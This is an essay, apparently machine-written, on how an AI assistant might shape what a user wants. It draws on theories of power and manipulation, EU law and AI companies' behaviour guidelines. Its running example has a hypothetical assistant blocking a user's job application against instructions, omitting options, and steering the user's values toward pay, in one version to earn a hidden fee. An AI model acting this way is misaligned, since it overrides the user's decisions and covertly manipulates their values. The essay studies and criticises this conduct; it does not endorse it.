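# Detecting AI influence over what users want

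## What does it mean to have power over what someone wants?

Having power over what someone wants means being able to change their desires so that they willingly do what suits somebody else. Steven Lukes calls this the third dimension of power in *Power* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book. The two more familiar dimensions are winning an open conflict and keeping a question from coming up. The idea grew out of arguments about American city politics, but it also bears on the relationship between a person and an AI assistant, a program that converses in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as sending email. People ask assistants for advice about work, money and their private lives. An assistant can affect what a user decides by obstructing them, leaving something out, or changing how much they care about one thing compared with another.

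### An example and some terms

Suppose an employer in another city offers a user a better-paid job, subject to a formal application. The user's partner works in the city where they both live now, and the user would like to stay close. The user asks an assistant for help deciding and gives it access to their email and the employer's application site.

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", so to prefer the new job is to prefer it to an alternative, here staying. A belief is whatever a person takes to be true, for instance that the train between the two cities takes three hours. A value is a broad goal, such as achievement or loyalty, that guides many preferences. The user may come to prefer the job through a change of belief, such as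 learning that the train takes only one hour, or may learn nothing new but come to care more about salary.

Coercion gets someone to comply through threats or by removing acceptable options, without changing what they want. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Agenda control means deciding which options, questions or considerations come up. Theorists dispute the definition of manipulation, but roughly, it works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning.

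### Dahl: who prevails in an open conflict

Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power* starts from the intuition that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. If Dahl stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn at a junction where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

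Dahl then puts a number on it. One of his students has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance where it was. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in 100. Dahl writes the amount of power as

M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that the person acts in the given way if the other party intervenes, and p₂ is the probability if the other party does not. The request has an M of 0 and the threat an M of 0.98. M can also fall below zero. A father whose request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming has what Dahl calls negative power. The formula leaves intention out, so M can be large for somebody who meant to have no effect at all.

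The sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had described small elites in control of American life, Mills nationally and Hunter in a single large city. Dahl thought neither had tested the claim against actual decisions, so for his study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), he wanted a measure of power he could count. As Lukes describes the method, Dahl recorded whose proposals passed and whose failed in decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, then ranked people by their share of successes. Different people came out on top in different areas, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ruled the city. The test only works when people openly disagree, because nobody can be seen to prevail if everyone asks for the same thing.

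In the job example, the assistant exercises this kind of power by blocking the application. The user decides to take the job and tells the assistant to submit the form. The assistant refuses and withdraws the draft, the user protests, and the deadline passes. The user still wants the job, and anyone who compares the instruction with the outcome can see that the assistant got its way. This is coercion under the definition above, because the assistant has removed an option.

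### Bachrach and Baratz: what never comes up

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a count of wins and losses covers only the issues that reach a decision. One of their examples was the Citizens Action Commission in New Haven, the city Dahl studied. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed any from the mayor, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it would have the same record if it were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it might dislike.

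Bachrach and Baratz called this neglected activity nondecision-making, which *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defines as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Their later study of Baltimore, which Lukes summarises, showed how the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to stop Black residents' demands from becoming politically threatening issues. Such conflict is covert. People have a grievance, which a researcher will find by asking them, but it never gets a hearing.

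The assistant can do something similar by leaving an option off a list. Suppose a user asks what their choices are about a job offer, and the assistant gives two, which are to take the job and move or to decline it and stay. It doesn't mention that the user could ask the new employer for three days a week of remote work. The user wanted both the salary and to have their partner nearby, and would have tried for that arrangement. Every sentence in the assistant's answer may be true, and the user chooses freely between the two options, but they feel cheated a month later when a friend mentions the missing one.

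Bachrach and Baratz kept one of Dahl's assumptions, that power requires conflict. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. Since he and the sentry agree, the gun plays no part, and the sentry has exerted no power over him. They even treat the brainwashing in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose victims must love Big Brother as well as obey him, as a case where power has turned into authority. By authority they mean compliance with a command that seems reasonable given one's own values. They do not ask how the soldier came to have those values, or who arranged it.

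### Lukes: wants that leave nothing to fight over

Lukes addresses that omission. He accepts that Bachrach and Baratz improved on Dahl, but criticizes them on three points. They still looked for decisions by individuals, although institutions and habits can keep an issue out of politics without anyone deciding to keep it out. They still required an observable conflict. And they assumed that people with no grievances have no interests that power could harm. Against the last two, he argues that one party can also exercise power over others by getting them "to have the desires you want them to have". The means he lists are ordinary ones: control of information, the mass media, and the way people grow up and learn their place. People subject to this power may accept their position because they can imagine no other, because it seems natural to them, or because they have come to value it.

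In the job example, the assistant now blocks nothing and leaves nothing out. It mentions remote work and gives correct figures for rent, salary and train times. But over several weeks of conversations, it keeps returning to pay. It asks about the user's career and seldom about the partner, treats a high salary as the mark of a life going well, and responds warmly to each step towards the move. By the end, the user's beliefs about the two cities are as accurate as they were at the start, but the user cares more about money and less about being close to the partner, ranks the job first, and applies gladly.

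Changing what a person cares about while the facts stay fixed is a purer case of power over wants than most of those Lukes discusses. In a short encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) describes the powerful as shaping perceptions and beliefs as well as preferences, and gives a large place to misleading people. His third dimension of power therefore overlaps with deception, but it also includes changes in what people care about that don't depend on deception. Lukes also thinks the powerful may bring about such changes unintentionally. However, he has humans in mind. In a preface for the book's reissue, printed in the magazine Circus Bazaar, he attributes social power to people and groups and declines to attribute it to machines or algorithms.

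Lukes ends his exposition by comparing what a researcher studies under each view. The table is based on this comparison, and the last row adds the job example.

| | One-dimensional view (Dahl) | Two-dimensional view (Bachrach and Baratz) | Three-dimensional view (Lukes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Decisions people take | Decisions, and nondecisions that keep issues out | Decisions, and control of the agenda even where nobody decides anything |
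| Issues | Key issues under dispute | Actual and potential issues | Actual and potential issues |
| Conflict | Open | Open or covert | Open, covert or latent |
| Interests | Policy preferences that people express by taking part in politics | Policy preferences and grievances | Preferences and grievances, and also real interests |
| The job example | The assistant blocks the application | The assistant leaves out remote work | The assistant makes pay matter more |

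In the last column, latent conflict is a clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people under them, who may not be aware of the clash. Real interests are roughly what people would want if they could choose free of the power in question. Scholars have long disagreed about whether anyone can identify them.

Later critics have questioned how much the scheme adds. In *Lukes on power*, Daniel Little says "dimensions" is the wrong word because it suggests quantities that vary independently, whereas the three items look more like tools in a toolkit. David Baldwin makes a more serious objection in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, which is that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers all three kinds and *Who Governs?* contains instances of each. Baldwin thinks Dahl's critics attacked one of the six measures of influence in that book and mistook it for his whole concept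 of power.

Baldwin seems right about the definition. If the assistant raises the probability that the user takes the job by 30 percentage points, M is 0.3 whether the assistant made a threat, left something out or changed what the user cares about. M therefore can't be used to find out which of these happened. That requires looking at different things in each case, and the three views are useful mainly for showing where to look.

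Lukes has also withdrawn part of his first account. In 1974 he defined the exercise of power as affecting people in a way that goes against their interests. By 2005 he called this a mistake, because a person can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, and power is a capacity that its holder may never use. He also regretted writing as if each person had a single set of interests, when people have many conflicting interests. The user with the job offer, for example, has an interest in the money and an interest in the partner.

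### Why the third kind is the hardest to observe

Any claim that one party had power over another includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Lukes points out that this is easy to establish in open conflict. If the user demanded to send the application and the assistant stopped it, the user would have sent it had the assistant not intervened. It is nearly as easy with a covert grievance, because the user can say what he or she would have asked for. But when the assistant has changed what the user wants, the user has no demand or grievance, and so cannot say what would have happened otherwise.

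The earlier writers saw this difficulty. Bachrach and Baratz quote a 1958 passage in which Dahl allows that an elite might have so much influence over ideas and attitudes that "a kind of false consensus will exist". Dahl still thought that only a study of concrete decisions could confirm it. In their book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that when everyone seems to accept the status quo, no researcher can establish whether the consensus is genuine, and they suggested leaving the problem to philosophers. Lukes answers that treating the absence of complaint as proof of genuine agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

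Even on Lukes's argument, though, silence is not evidence of power. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected to theories of this kind that if people don't behave as the theory says they would when left to themselves, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and an observer can't tell which. Lukes also mentions two other explanations for silence. James Scott held that people under domination mostly see their situation clearly and hide their dissent to survive, while Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences says that people limit their desires to what seems feasible. A user who stops talking about the partner may have come to care less, may be keeping the subject from an assistant that never takes it up, or may have given up on finding a way to have both.

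Lukes asks for indirect evidence of what people would have wanted or done without the influence, and of the mechanism by which the influence worked. His best case is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, did not do so until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from arising, with hardly any action by the company itself. East Chicago's response provides an estimate of what Gary would otherwise have done. Lukes adds that people would presumably rather not breathe poison, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs.

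Baldwin replies that this proviso "goes to the heart of the matter", because steelworkers may have had to weigh their lungs against their wages. The job offer involves the same kind of choice, between a partner and a salary. A sensible person could put either first, so the choice alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. Two users may have the same conversations with the assistant, take the same job and report the same satisfaction, even though one had always cared most about money and needed some help to admit it, while the other would have stayed if the assistant had talked about something else.

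## Do tests for coercion, deception and consent miss it?

To find out whether somebody has influenced a person wrongly, people usually check whether anyone forced them, whether anyone lied to them, and whether they agreed to what happened. In the last version of the job example, the assistant said nothing false and blocked nothing, and the user applied gladly. If the user came to harm all the same, none of these checks would find it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

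1. Someone testing for coercion looks for threats or removed options.
2. Someone testing for deception looks for false beliefs that another party deliberately caused.
3. Someone testing for consent looks for informed agreement.
4. Some influence on what people want involves no threats, removed options or false beliefs, and the people concerned have agreed to it.
5. Some of that influence is harmful.
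6. Therefore the three tests, even together, miss some harmful influence.

The conclusion follows only if a single case both passes every test and does harm. Finding one case that passes and another that does harm would not be enough, because the harmful cases might all involve lies and so fail the test for deception. Whether the job example does harm depends on what makes it wrong to shape somebody's wants, which philosophers dispute. It is easier to settle whether the example passes the tests.

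### The job offer under each test

Suppose the user signed up for the assistant willingly, turned on its memory of earlier conversations, and asked for help with the decision. As before, the assistant is truthful and presents every option, but it dwells on pay and responds warmly to each step towards the move.

The coercion test comes out negative because the user could decline the job at any point and lose nothing. Joseph Raz, quoted in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), holds that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The only thing in the example that resembles pressure is the assistant's warmth. A user who enjoys its approval may find it slightly unpleasant to mention the partner and get a flat reply. Ruth Faden, Tom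 Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a stronger case, in which a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. They class this as manipulation, because the patient could still refuse without overwhelming difficulty. By that standard, a chatbot's cooler tone isn't coercion either.

The deception test is harder to assess, because true statements can still change a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon tells them it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. The changed choice may not reflect a changed want, but an investigator can check every sentence for truth and still not know whether the wording made a difference.

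A stricter test for deception would also cover what the user believes about the assistant. Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that hiding one's aims or methods is deception in a broad sense, because it misleads the other person about what one is doing. If the company behind the assistant earns a fee whenever a user accepts a job, but presents the assistant as a neutral adviser, it deliberately gives the user a false belief. That would count as deception under this test.

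However, the company can fix that with a notice on the opening screen saying that it earns a fee and that the assistant dwells on pay for that reason. The user reads the notice, believes it and carries on, but three weeks later pay matters more to them than it did before. Klenk describes a similar case. Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches, and she knows exactly why. She had not planned to have children and does her best to ignore the adverts, but she begins to doubt her decision. Zaire is invented, so the case shows only that such influence is conceivable, but nothing in it seems far-fetched.

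An investigator might still object that the user now falsely believes that a high salary makes a life go well. To show that this belief is false, the investigator would have to know how much a salary is really worth compared with living near a partner. People like tests for deception partly because applying them doesn't require answering such questions about value.

### Why consent is the weakest test

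The consent test may also miss the influence, because the user agreed to use the assistant. Agreeing to that is different from agreeing to care less about one's partner, and an investigator has to decide which agreement matters.

Medical ethicists often require that nobody manipulated a person into consenting for the consent to be valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The consent test therefore can't be run on its own. To know whether the user's agreement counts, an investigator must already know whether the assistant manipulated the user, which is what the investigator was trying to find out.

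Leaving the requirement out doesn't help, because the answer then depends on when somebody asks for consent. Suppose the user gives each option a score out of 10 for pay and another for closeness to the partner. The new job scores 8 for pay and 2 for closeness, while staying scores 5 and 9. Let w be the weight the user puts on pay, and 1 − w the weight on closeness. Then

job = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

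staying = 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

and the user prefers the job whenever w is above 0.7. At the start w is 0.5, so the job gets 5 points and staying gets 7. After three weeks with the assistant w is 0.8, and the job gets 6.8 points against 5.8 for staying.

If the company had described the whole process beforehand and asked for permission, the user would probably have refused, because the process led to an option they rated two points worse. If the company asks afterwards, the user approves, because they now rate that option as the better one. The scores of 8, 2, 5 and 9 are the same both times, so the user hasn't learned anything about the job or the city. Only the weights differ, because the assistant changed them.

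An investigator who always trusts the earlier answer will condemn every unforeseen change of heart, including those that people are later right to be glad of. If the investigator always trusts the later answer instead, they will approve of any influence strong enough to make people grateful for it, and they can't distinguish this user from one whose w was 0.8 all along. Asking every week is no better, because by the time the user answers, the previous week's conversations have already influenced them.

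Consent given in advance is valid when the person agrees to a specific change. Someone who hires a career coach to become more ambitious has agreed to a higher w. People can also knowingly accept open-ended change, as many do when they move abroad or have a child. But a person who asks an assistant for help with a decision has usually agreed to neither. If nobody foresaw that the conversations would change how much the partner mattered, nobody could have described that change well enough for the user to give informed consent.

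So the job example passes the tests for coercion and deception, at least once the company has put up its notice. It passes the consent test only if opting in is enough for consent. On a stricter reading, the result is unclear. That is also a failure of the test, because an investigator who can't say whether consent was valid has not detected a harm, but it is a different failure from the one in the argument.

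### What laws and company policies cover

Lawmakers and AI companies rarely rely on the three tests alone. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban therefore covers more than deception. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is transparent and respects a person's autonomy.

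Lawmakers have since amended the Act, but the changes matter little here. According to the European Parliament's June press release *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces a further ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent. The EU may also tighten its rules on interface design. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported in November on a draft that would ban ten manipulative designs.

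Article 5 would be hard to apply to the job example. The user is well informed, and the company's lawyer would argue that nothing impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision and that a better-paid job is not a significant harm. A regulator could reply that a person can have all the facts and still decide badly because something has skewed how they weigh them, but the regulator would then have to prove that this happened.

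The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, so it too covers more than deception. But the Code focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so influence over one user with a job offer would matter only if very many other users were affected too.

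*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a more detailed definition. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case. The researchers separate harm in the process, which is present whenever somebody attempts manipulation, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for the person. They say Article 5 and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes. They want to look at the process as well, partly because it is what a developer can observe before releasing a model.

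Akbulut and colleagues' definition is wider than the EU's in one respect, because it doesn't require significant harm. It is still unclear whether the definition covers the job example. Repetition and warmth may exploit a bias, but an assistant can also mention a salary many times because it is relevant. The word "deliberately" also excludes an assistant that exploits a bias without anyone having intended it.

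Two company documents on how assistants should behave come closer to covering this kind of influence. OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025 version) tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as forms of steering. The job example involves selective emphasis, but the wording seems to require an agenda behind it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only where these are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. That last check would probably catch the version in which the company hides its fee, but not the version with the notice.

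All of these rules therefore cover more than deception, but none mentions a change in how much a person cares about one thing compared with another. Only the wording of OpenAI's clause on emphasis plainly fits what the assistant did.

### Theories of manipulation as a fourth test

The main weakness of the argument above is that it leaves out manipulation. Philosophers have long treated manipulation as separate from force and fraud, so a defender of existing theory can accept every step and propose adding a fourth test, for manipulation. If a good theory of manipulation covers the job example, nobody needs a new idea about power over wants to condemn it.

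The assistant's warmth counts as manipulation under a very broad theory, such as one that defines manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, or as any non-rational influence on how people form preferences. But so do graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview, all of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as non-rational influences that hardly seem manipulative. Shlomo Cohen accepts this kind of result and argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is not even typically bad. That position is consistent, but a test that also picks out dressing up for an interview would be of little use to an investigator looking for harmful influence. Narrower theories are more useful because they are meant to distinguish manipulation from other non-rational influence.

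**Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In related work, they call influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The user in the job example probably hasn't noticed how seldom the partner comes up. It's debatable whether they could easily notice, because they can reread the whole conversation, but few people would think to count topics over three weeks.

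With the notice on the opening screen, the influence is no longer hidden, so the theory no longer applies. Klenk thinks this is the wrong result and cites several cases of open manipulation. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about a trip to New York that she cancels it, although his tactic may be obvious. Klenk also points out that, under this theory, the manipulation stops if the user catches on midway, even though the assistant carries on exactly as before. Whether someone has done wrong would then depend on how alert the victim is, and governments could claim to have solved the problem by telling users to pay more attention.

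**Faulty mental states.** In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Somebody can therefore manipulate a person with true statements, for example by flooding them with facts irrelevant to their decision.

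One of Noggle's examples closely resembles the job offer. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to have dinner, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks. He is trying to make Gretel give his preference more weight than she should, not to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants. Noggle calls this manipulation without hesitation.

However, the theory can miss cases because Noggle judges influence by the standards of the person exerting it. He argues that lying works the same way, since a liar says what he or she believes to be false, and that it makes little sense to forbid something people can't tell they are doing. So Hansel manipulates only if he knows his preference deserves less weight. Somebody who sincerely preaches a terrible view is not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that this person may be doing something worse. Similarly, if the company honestly believes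 that people should put their careers first, it isn't manipulating the user. A company that has no opinion and only wants its fee may not count as manipulating the user either, because it isn't trying to lead the user away from anything it regards as ideal.

Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge the fault by an objective standard, so the company's opinions don't matter. But then someone has to decide how much weight on pay is too much. Noggle doubts that an objective standard of relevance or appropriate emotion can be found, and the job example supports him, since sensible people could give pay a weight w of either 0.5 or 0.8. In his newer account, published in 2025, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgment. A user who has come to care more about pay and then takes the better-paid job has made no obvious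 mistake of either kind.

**Carelessness about reasons.** Klenk's own theory deals with the indifferent company much better. On this view, somebody manipulates another person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it. The company uses warmth because it leads users to accept jobs, and would use it whether or not it helped them see a reason for moving, so it manipulates them with or without the notice. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces the word "carelessness" with "indifference" because readers had pictured lazy people rather than schemers.

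A positive result on this test doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. Klenk counts it as manipulation when parents get small children to do things without explaining why, and suspects that manipulation of this sort is often permissible. The definition also misses some influence, because it concerns only reasons in favour of what the influencer wants. An assistant that picks its messages because they reveal real reasons to take the job, such as the pension or the chance of promotion, is not indifferent to reasons, even if it never mentions the reasons for staying. Scrupulous one-sided advocacy is therefore not manipulation under this definition, however much it changes what the user cares about.

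**Unconscious motives.** Eric Cave's theory is the narrowest. Cave separates a person's concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives they are not conscious of, and defines motive manipulation as influence that works through these unconscious motives. In one of his examples, someone who doesn't want to see a play gets their companion to miss the opening by triggering a half-buried compulsion to go home and check the stove. The user in the job example consciously cares about both the salary and the partner, so an assistant could strengthen one concern relative to the other without touching any unconscious motive. Cave's theory would apply if the warmth worked on a need for approval that the user doesn't know about. Cave does not claim that all manipulation takes this form.

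### What is left outside all four

Whether the theories cover the job example thus depends on details not yet specified. The table gives four versions. In each, the assistant says only true things, the user has opted in, and the user ends up caring more about pay. In the first two, the company cares only about its fee.

| Version | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Carelessness about reasons | Unconscious motives |
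|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company hides its fee | Yes, if the assistant exploits a weakness and the user couldn't easily notice | Only if the company thinks pay deserves less weight | Yes | Only if the warmth works on an unconscious need |
| The company announces its fee | No | Same as above | Yes | Same as above |
| The company sincerely believes careers should come first, says so, and has the assistant give only real reasons for moving | No | No | No | No |
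| The assistant dwells on pay and nobody intended it to | Doubtful | No | No on the original definition, perhaps on a later one | Doubtful |

The reply from existing theory works for the first two versions. A company that shapes what users want to earn a fee, without caring whether they have reason to want it, is manipulating them even if it announces the fee. These are also the versions most people would object to. So the three tests do miss some cases, but theories of manipulation cover a good part of them, and Klenk's covers the most.

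The sincere company's behavior doesn't fit any of the four theories' definitions, because it is open about its view, believes what it says, and gives reasons. An uncle who did the same might be tiresome, but few people would accuse him of harming anyone. If it is wrong for an assistant to do this, the reason must be something other than the behavior itself, perhaps the number of people the assistant talks to or how much they depend on it. The case isn't harmful just because no definition covers it. The argument needs step 5 as well as step 4, and step 5 is in doubt here.

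The unintended version is harder to dismiss. The user may be just as badly off as if the company had planned it, but the original theories mostly require someone to have an aim. Klenk's later essay, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, also covers influence that nobody intends but that is not accidental, including influence by recommender systems and generative AI. What the system is optimised for takes the place of an intention. If engineers train an assistant to keep people talking, and talk about pay keeps them talking, its emphasis on pay is not accidental. If the emphasis comes from a quirk in the training data that serves no purpose, it remains outside all four theories, although the effect on the user is the same.

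All four versions could produce the same conversation, word for word. The notice about the fee appears on a different screen, and the company's beliefs and the reasons for the assistant's habits don't appear in the chat at all. An investigator with only the transcript could count how often the assistant mentioned pay, but couldn't tell which version in the table produced the conversation.

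## When is shaping someone's wants wrong?

Teachers, friends and books change what people want, and most people are glad of it. A student who is indifferent to poetry may come to love it during a course without knowing how the teacher did it. *Noumenal power revisited* (Forst, 2018) argues that a good teacher exercises power over a student who trusts her word, and that teaching often works on people's reasoning in ways they can't trace afterwards. Lukes would not call this power, but he accepts that much of what people take to be true, right and good comes from their upbringing.

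A change in someone's wants is therefore not a harm in itself. In the job example, a friend who loved her own career might have raised the weight w that the user puts on pay from 0.5 to 0.8, as the assistant did, and nobody would investigate her. To condemn the assistant, we need a further condition. Theorists have suggested that the new want must go against the person's real interests, that the person must disapprove of it, that they would object to how it arose, or that somebody must hold unchecked power over them.

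### Real interests

On Lukes's view, shaping someone's wants is wrong if it leads them away from their real interests, meaning what they would choose free of the shaper's power. He insists that the person concerned, not the powerful, decides what these interests are, by "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy", for example by taking part in democratic politics. He also insists that claims about real interests are hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. The political theorist William Connolly has a similar account, in which one policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person, after experiencing the results of both, would choose those of the first.

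In the job offer example, the hypothesis would be that without the assistant, the user would put w below 0.7 and prefer to stay. An investigator could suspend the assistant for a month and then ask the user for w again. A drop to 0.55 would support the hypothesis, since the job would then score 5.3 points and staying 6.8. If w were still 0.8, the investigator would have learned less, because the user might always have felt that way or the influence might have lasted. Connolly's version has the same difficulty. Even after spending a year in each city, the user would still need some value of w to compare the two years.

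Lukes's best evidence that people do revise their wants in this way comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India. Members who had believed that traditions of deference were good quickly stopped believing it. Lukes finds this compelling, provided nobody else was pressuring the members.

That proviso is one of several weak points that Ted Benton identified in 1981. Benton asked how anyone could know that the power had weakened enough for the person's choice to count, and how to rule out influence from a third party. A user who spends a month without the assistant is still influenced by colleagues, parents and advertisements. Benton also objected that the observer chooses which conditions count as autonomous, and so still decides what the person's interests are. And if those conditions differ enough from the person's actual upbringing,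 it is hard to see why the chooser would be the same person. An earlier critic, Bradshaw, thought that stripping away influences this way would end in a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena".

The best-known complaint is that the idea is condescending. Marxists used the term false consciousness for workers' failure to see their own class interests, and Bradshaw accused Lukes of using a Marxist notion without the Marxism. Colin Hay wrote in 1997 that Lukes's account treats the ordinary person as an "ideological dupe" whose true interests only an academic in an ivory tower can see. In the job example, the investigator would be telling a contented adult that their wish for more money isn't really theirs.

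In his reply in the 2005 edition, Lukes conceded that the Marxist vocabulary sounds patronising, but argued that nobody can even ask whether power has shaped people's desires without taking a standpoint outside those desires. Taking that standpoint doesn't imply that everyone is a dupe. John Stuart Mill, for example, argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men had used education to make women willing subjects, but he also pointed out that more and more women could see this. Lukes now understands false consciousness as the product of a power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and keeping people from recognising where their desires come from. He later defended the notion again in an essay, *In Defense of "False Consciousness"*. Harcourt (2011) responded to that essay in *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault, to the Present*.

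Lukes now accepts that people's interests conflict, so he also denies that there is one correct list of real interests. He considers a fundamentalist Christian who refuses life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it means damnation. This person has an interest in both surviving and obeying God, and no formula determines which is the real one. He concludes that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher has to justify the choice.

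The reply to Hay seems right, but these revisions make the test much less useful for the job offer. If real interests depend on the researcher's purpose, then a researcher who studies incomes and one who studies families could reach opposite conclusions about the same user. The new account of false consciousness doesn't settle the matter either, because the user knows the facts about both cities and is mistaken, if at all, only about why pay has come to matter so much. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* stays closer to Marx. On its account, ideological beliefs are false, and accepting them is against the interests of the people who hold them, who may be wrong even about what is in their intrinsic interest. But applying this to the user again requires deciding how much a salary is really worth.

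Keith Dowding offers a more modest notion, "best interests", which avoids the problem in some cases. He points out that people can act against their wider interests simply because their options are too few. The steelworkers in Gary had to trade clean air against jobs, but their best interest was to have both, which would have required pollution controls across the whole United States so that no town lost out. The job offer may have a similar solution. Suppose the employer would agree to three days a week of remote work, and the user scores this 8 for pay and 7 for closeness. Then

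remote work = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

which gives 7.5 points when w is 0.5 and 7.8 when w is 0.8. Both beat the alternatives, so remote work is in the user's best interest at either weight, and nobody has to say which weight is the true one. If the employer refuses, however, the user is back to choosing between the job and staying, and the answer again depends on w.

Dowding also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from people's wants must have shaped them. He calls some groups "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. A company that earns a fee when users take better-paid jobs may simply be lucky that so many people already care about pay. Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply in *Power and Luck* that this luck often results from earlier uses of power, because powerful people influence what others recognise as their interests.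 They cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax. Republicans often presented repeal as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up a tiny share of the assets taxed. Both points seem sound, but the estate tax campaign mainly misled people about facts, and the example doesn't show that anyone changed what the farmers cared about.

The test has a counterexample even if investigators could find out what people would choose freely. Suppose the company that hides its fee has a user who had always cared most about money but was slow to admit it. After a month without the assistant, w is still 0.8. The company has moved this user towards their real interests, so by this test it has done nothing wrong, although it would have pushed any other user just as hard. Lukes considered the answer that everyone has a real interest in their own autonomy, which would make such control harmful. He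 was attracted to it but did not adopt it, because it would turn most influence into an exercise of power. He preferred to say that the power ends once the person recognises their real interests, and admitted that this could be misused to justify paternalism.

R. A. Young objected to Lukes that people may act against their interests even when nobody has power over them. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981) replies that this misreads Lukes, who holds that a person can freely do something foolish but can't have interests unconnected to what they would freely prefer. This reply preserves Lukes's definition, but it means that a single choice made during the month off, wise or foolish, would not be enough to establish the user's real interests.

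### Approval on reflection

One possible test is to ask people what they think of their wants now. By this test, shaping a want is wrong if the person, after thinking about it, would rather not have it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that want and would like to be a painter. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such attitudes meta-preferences and mention people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they did not.

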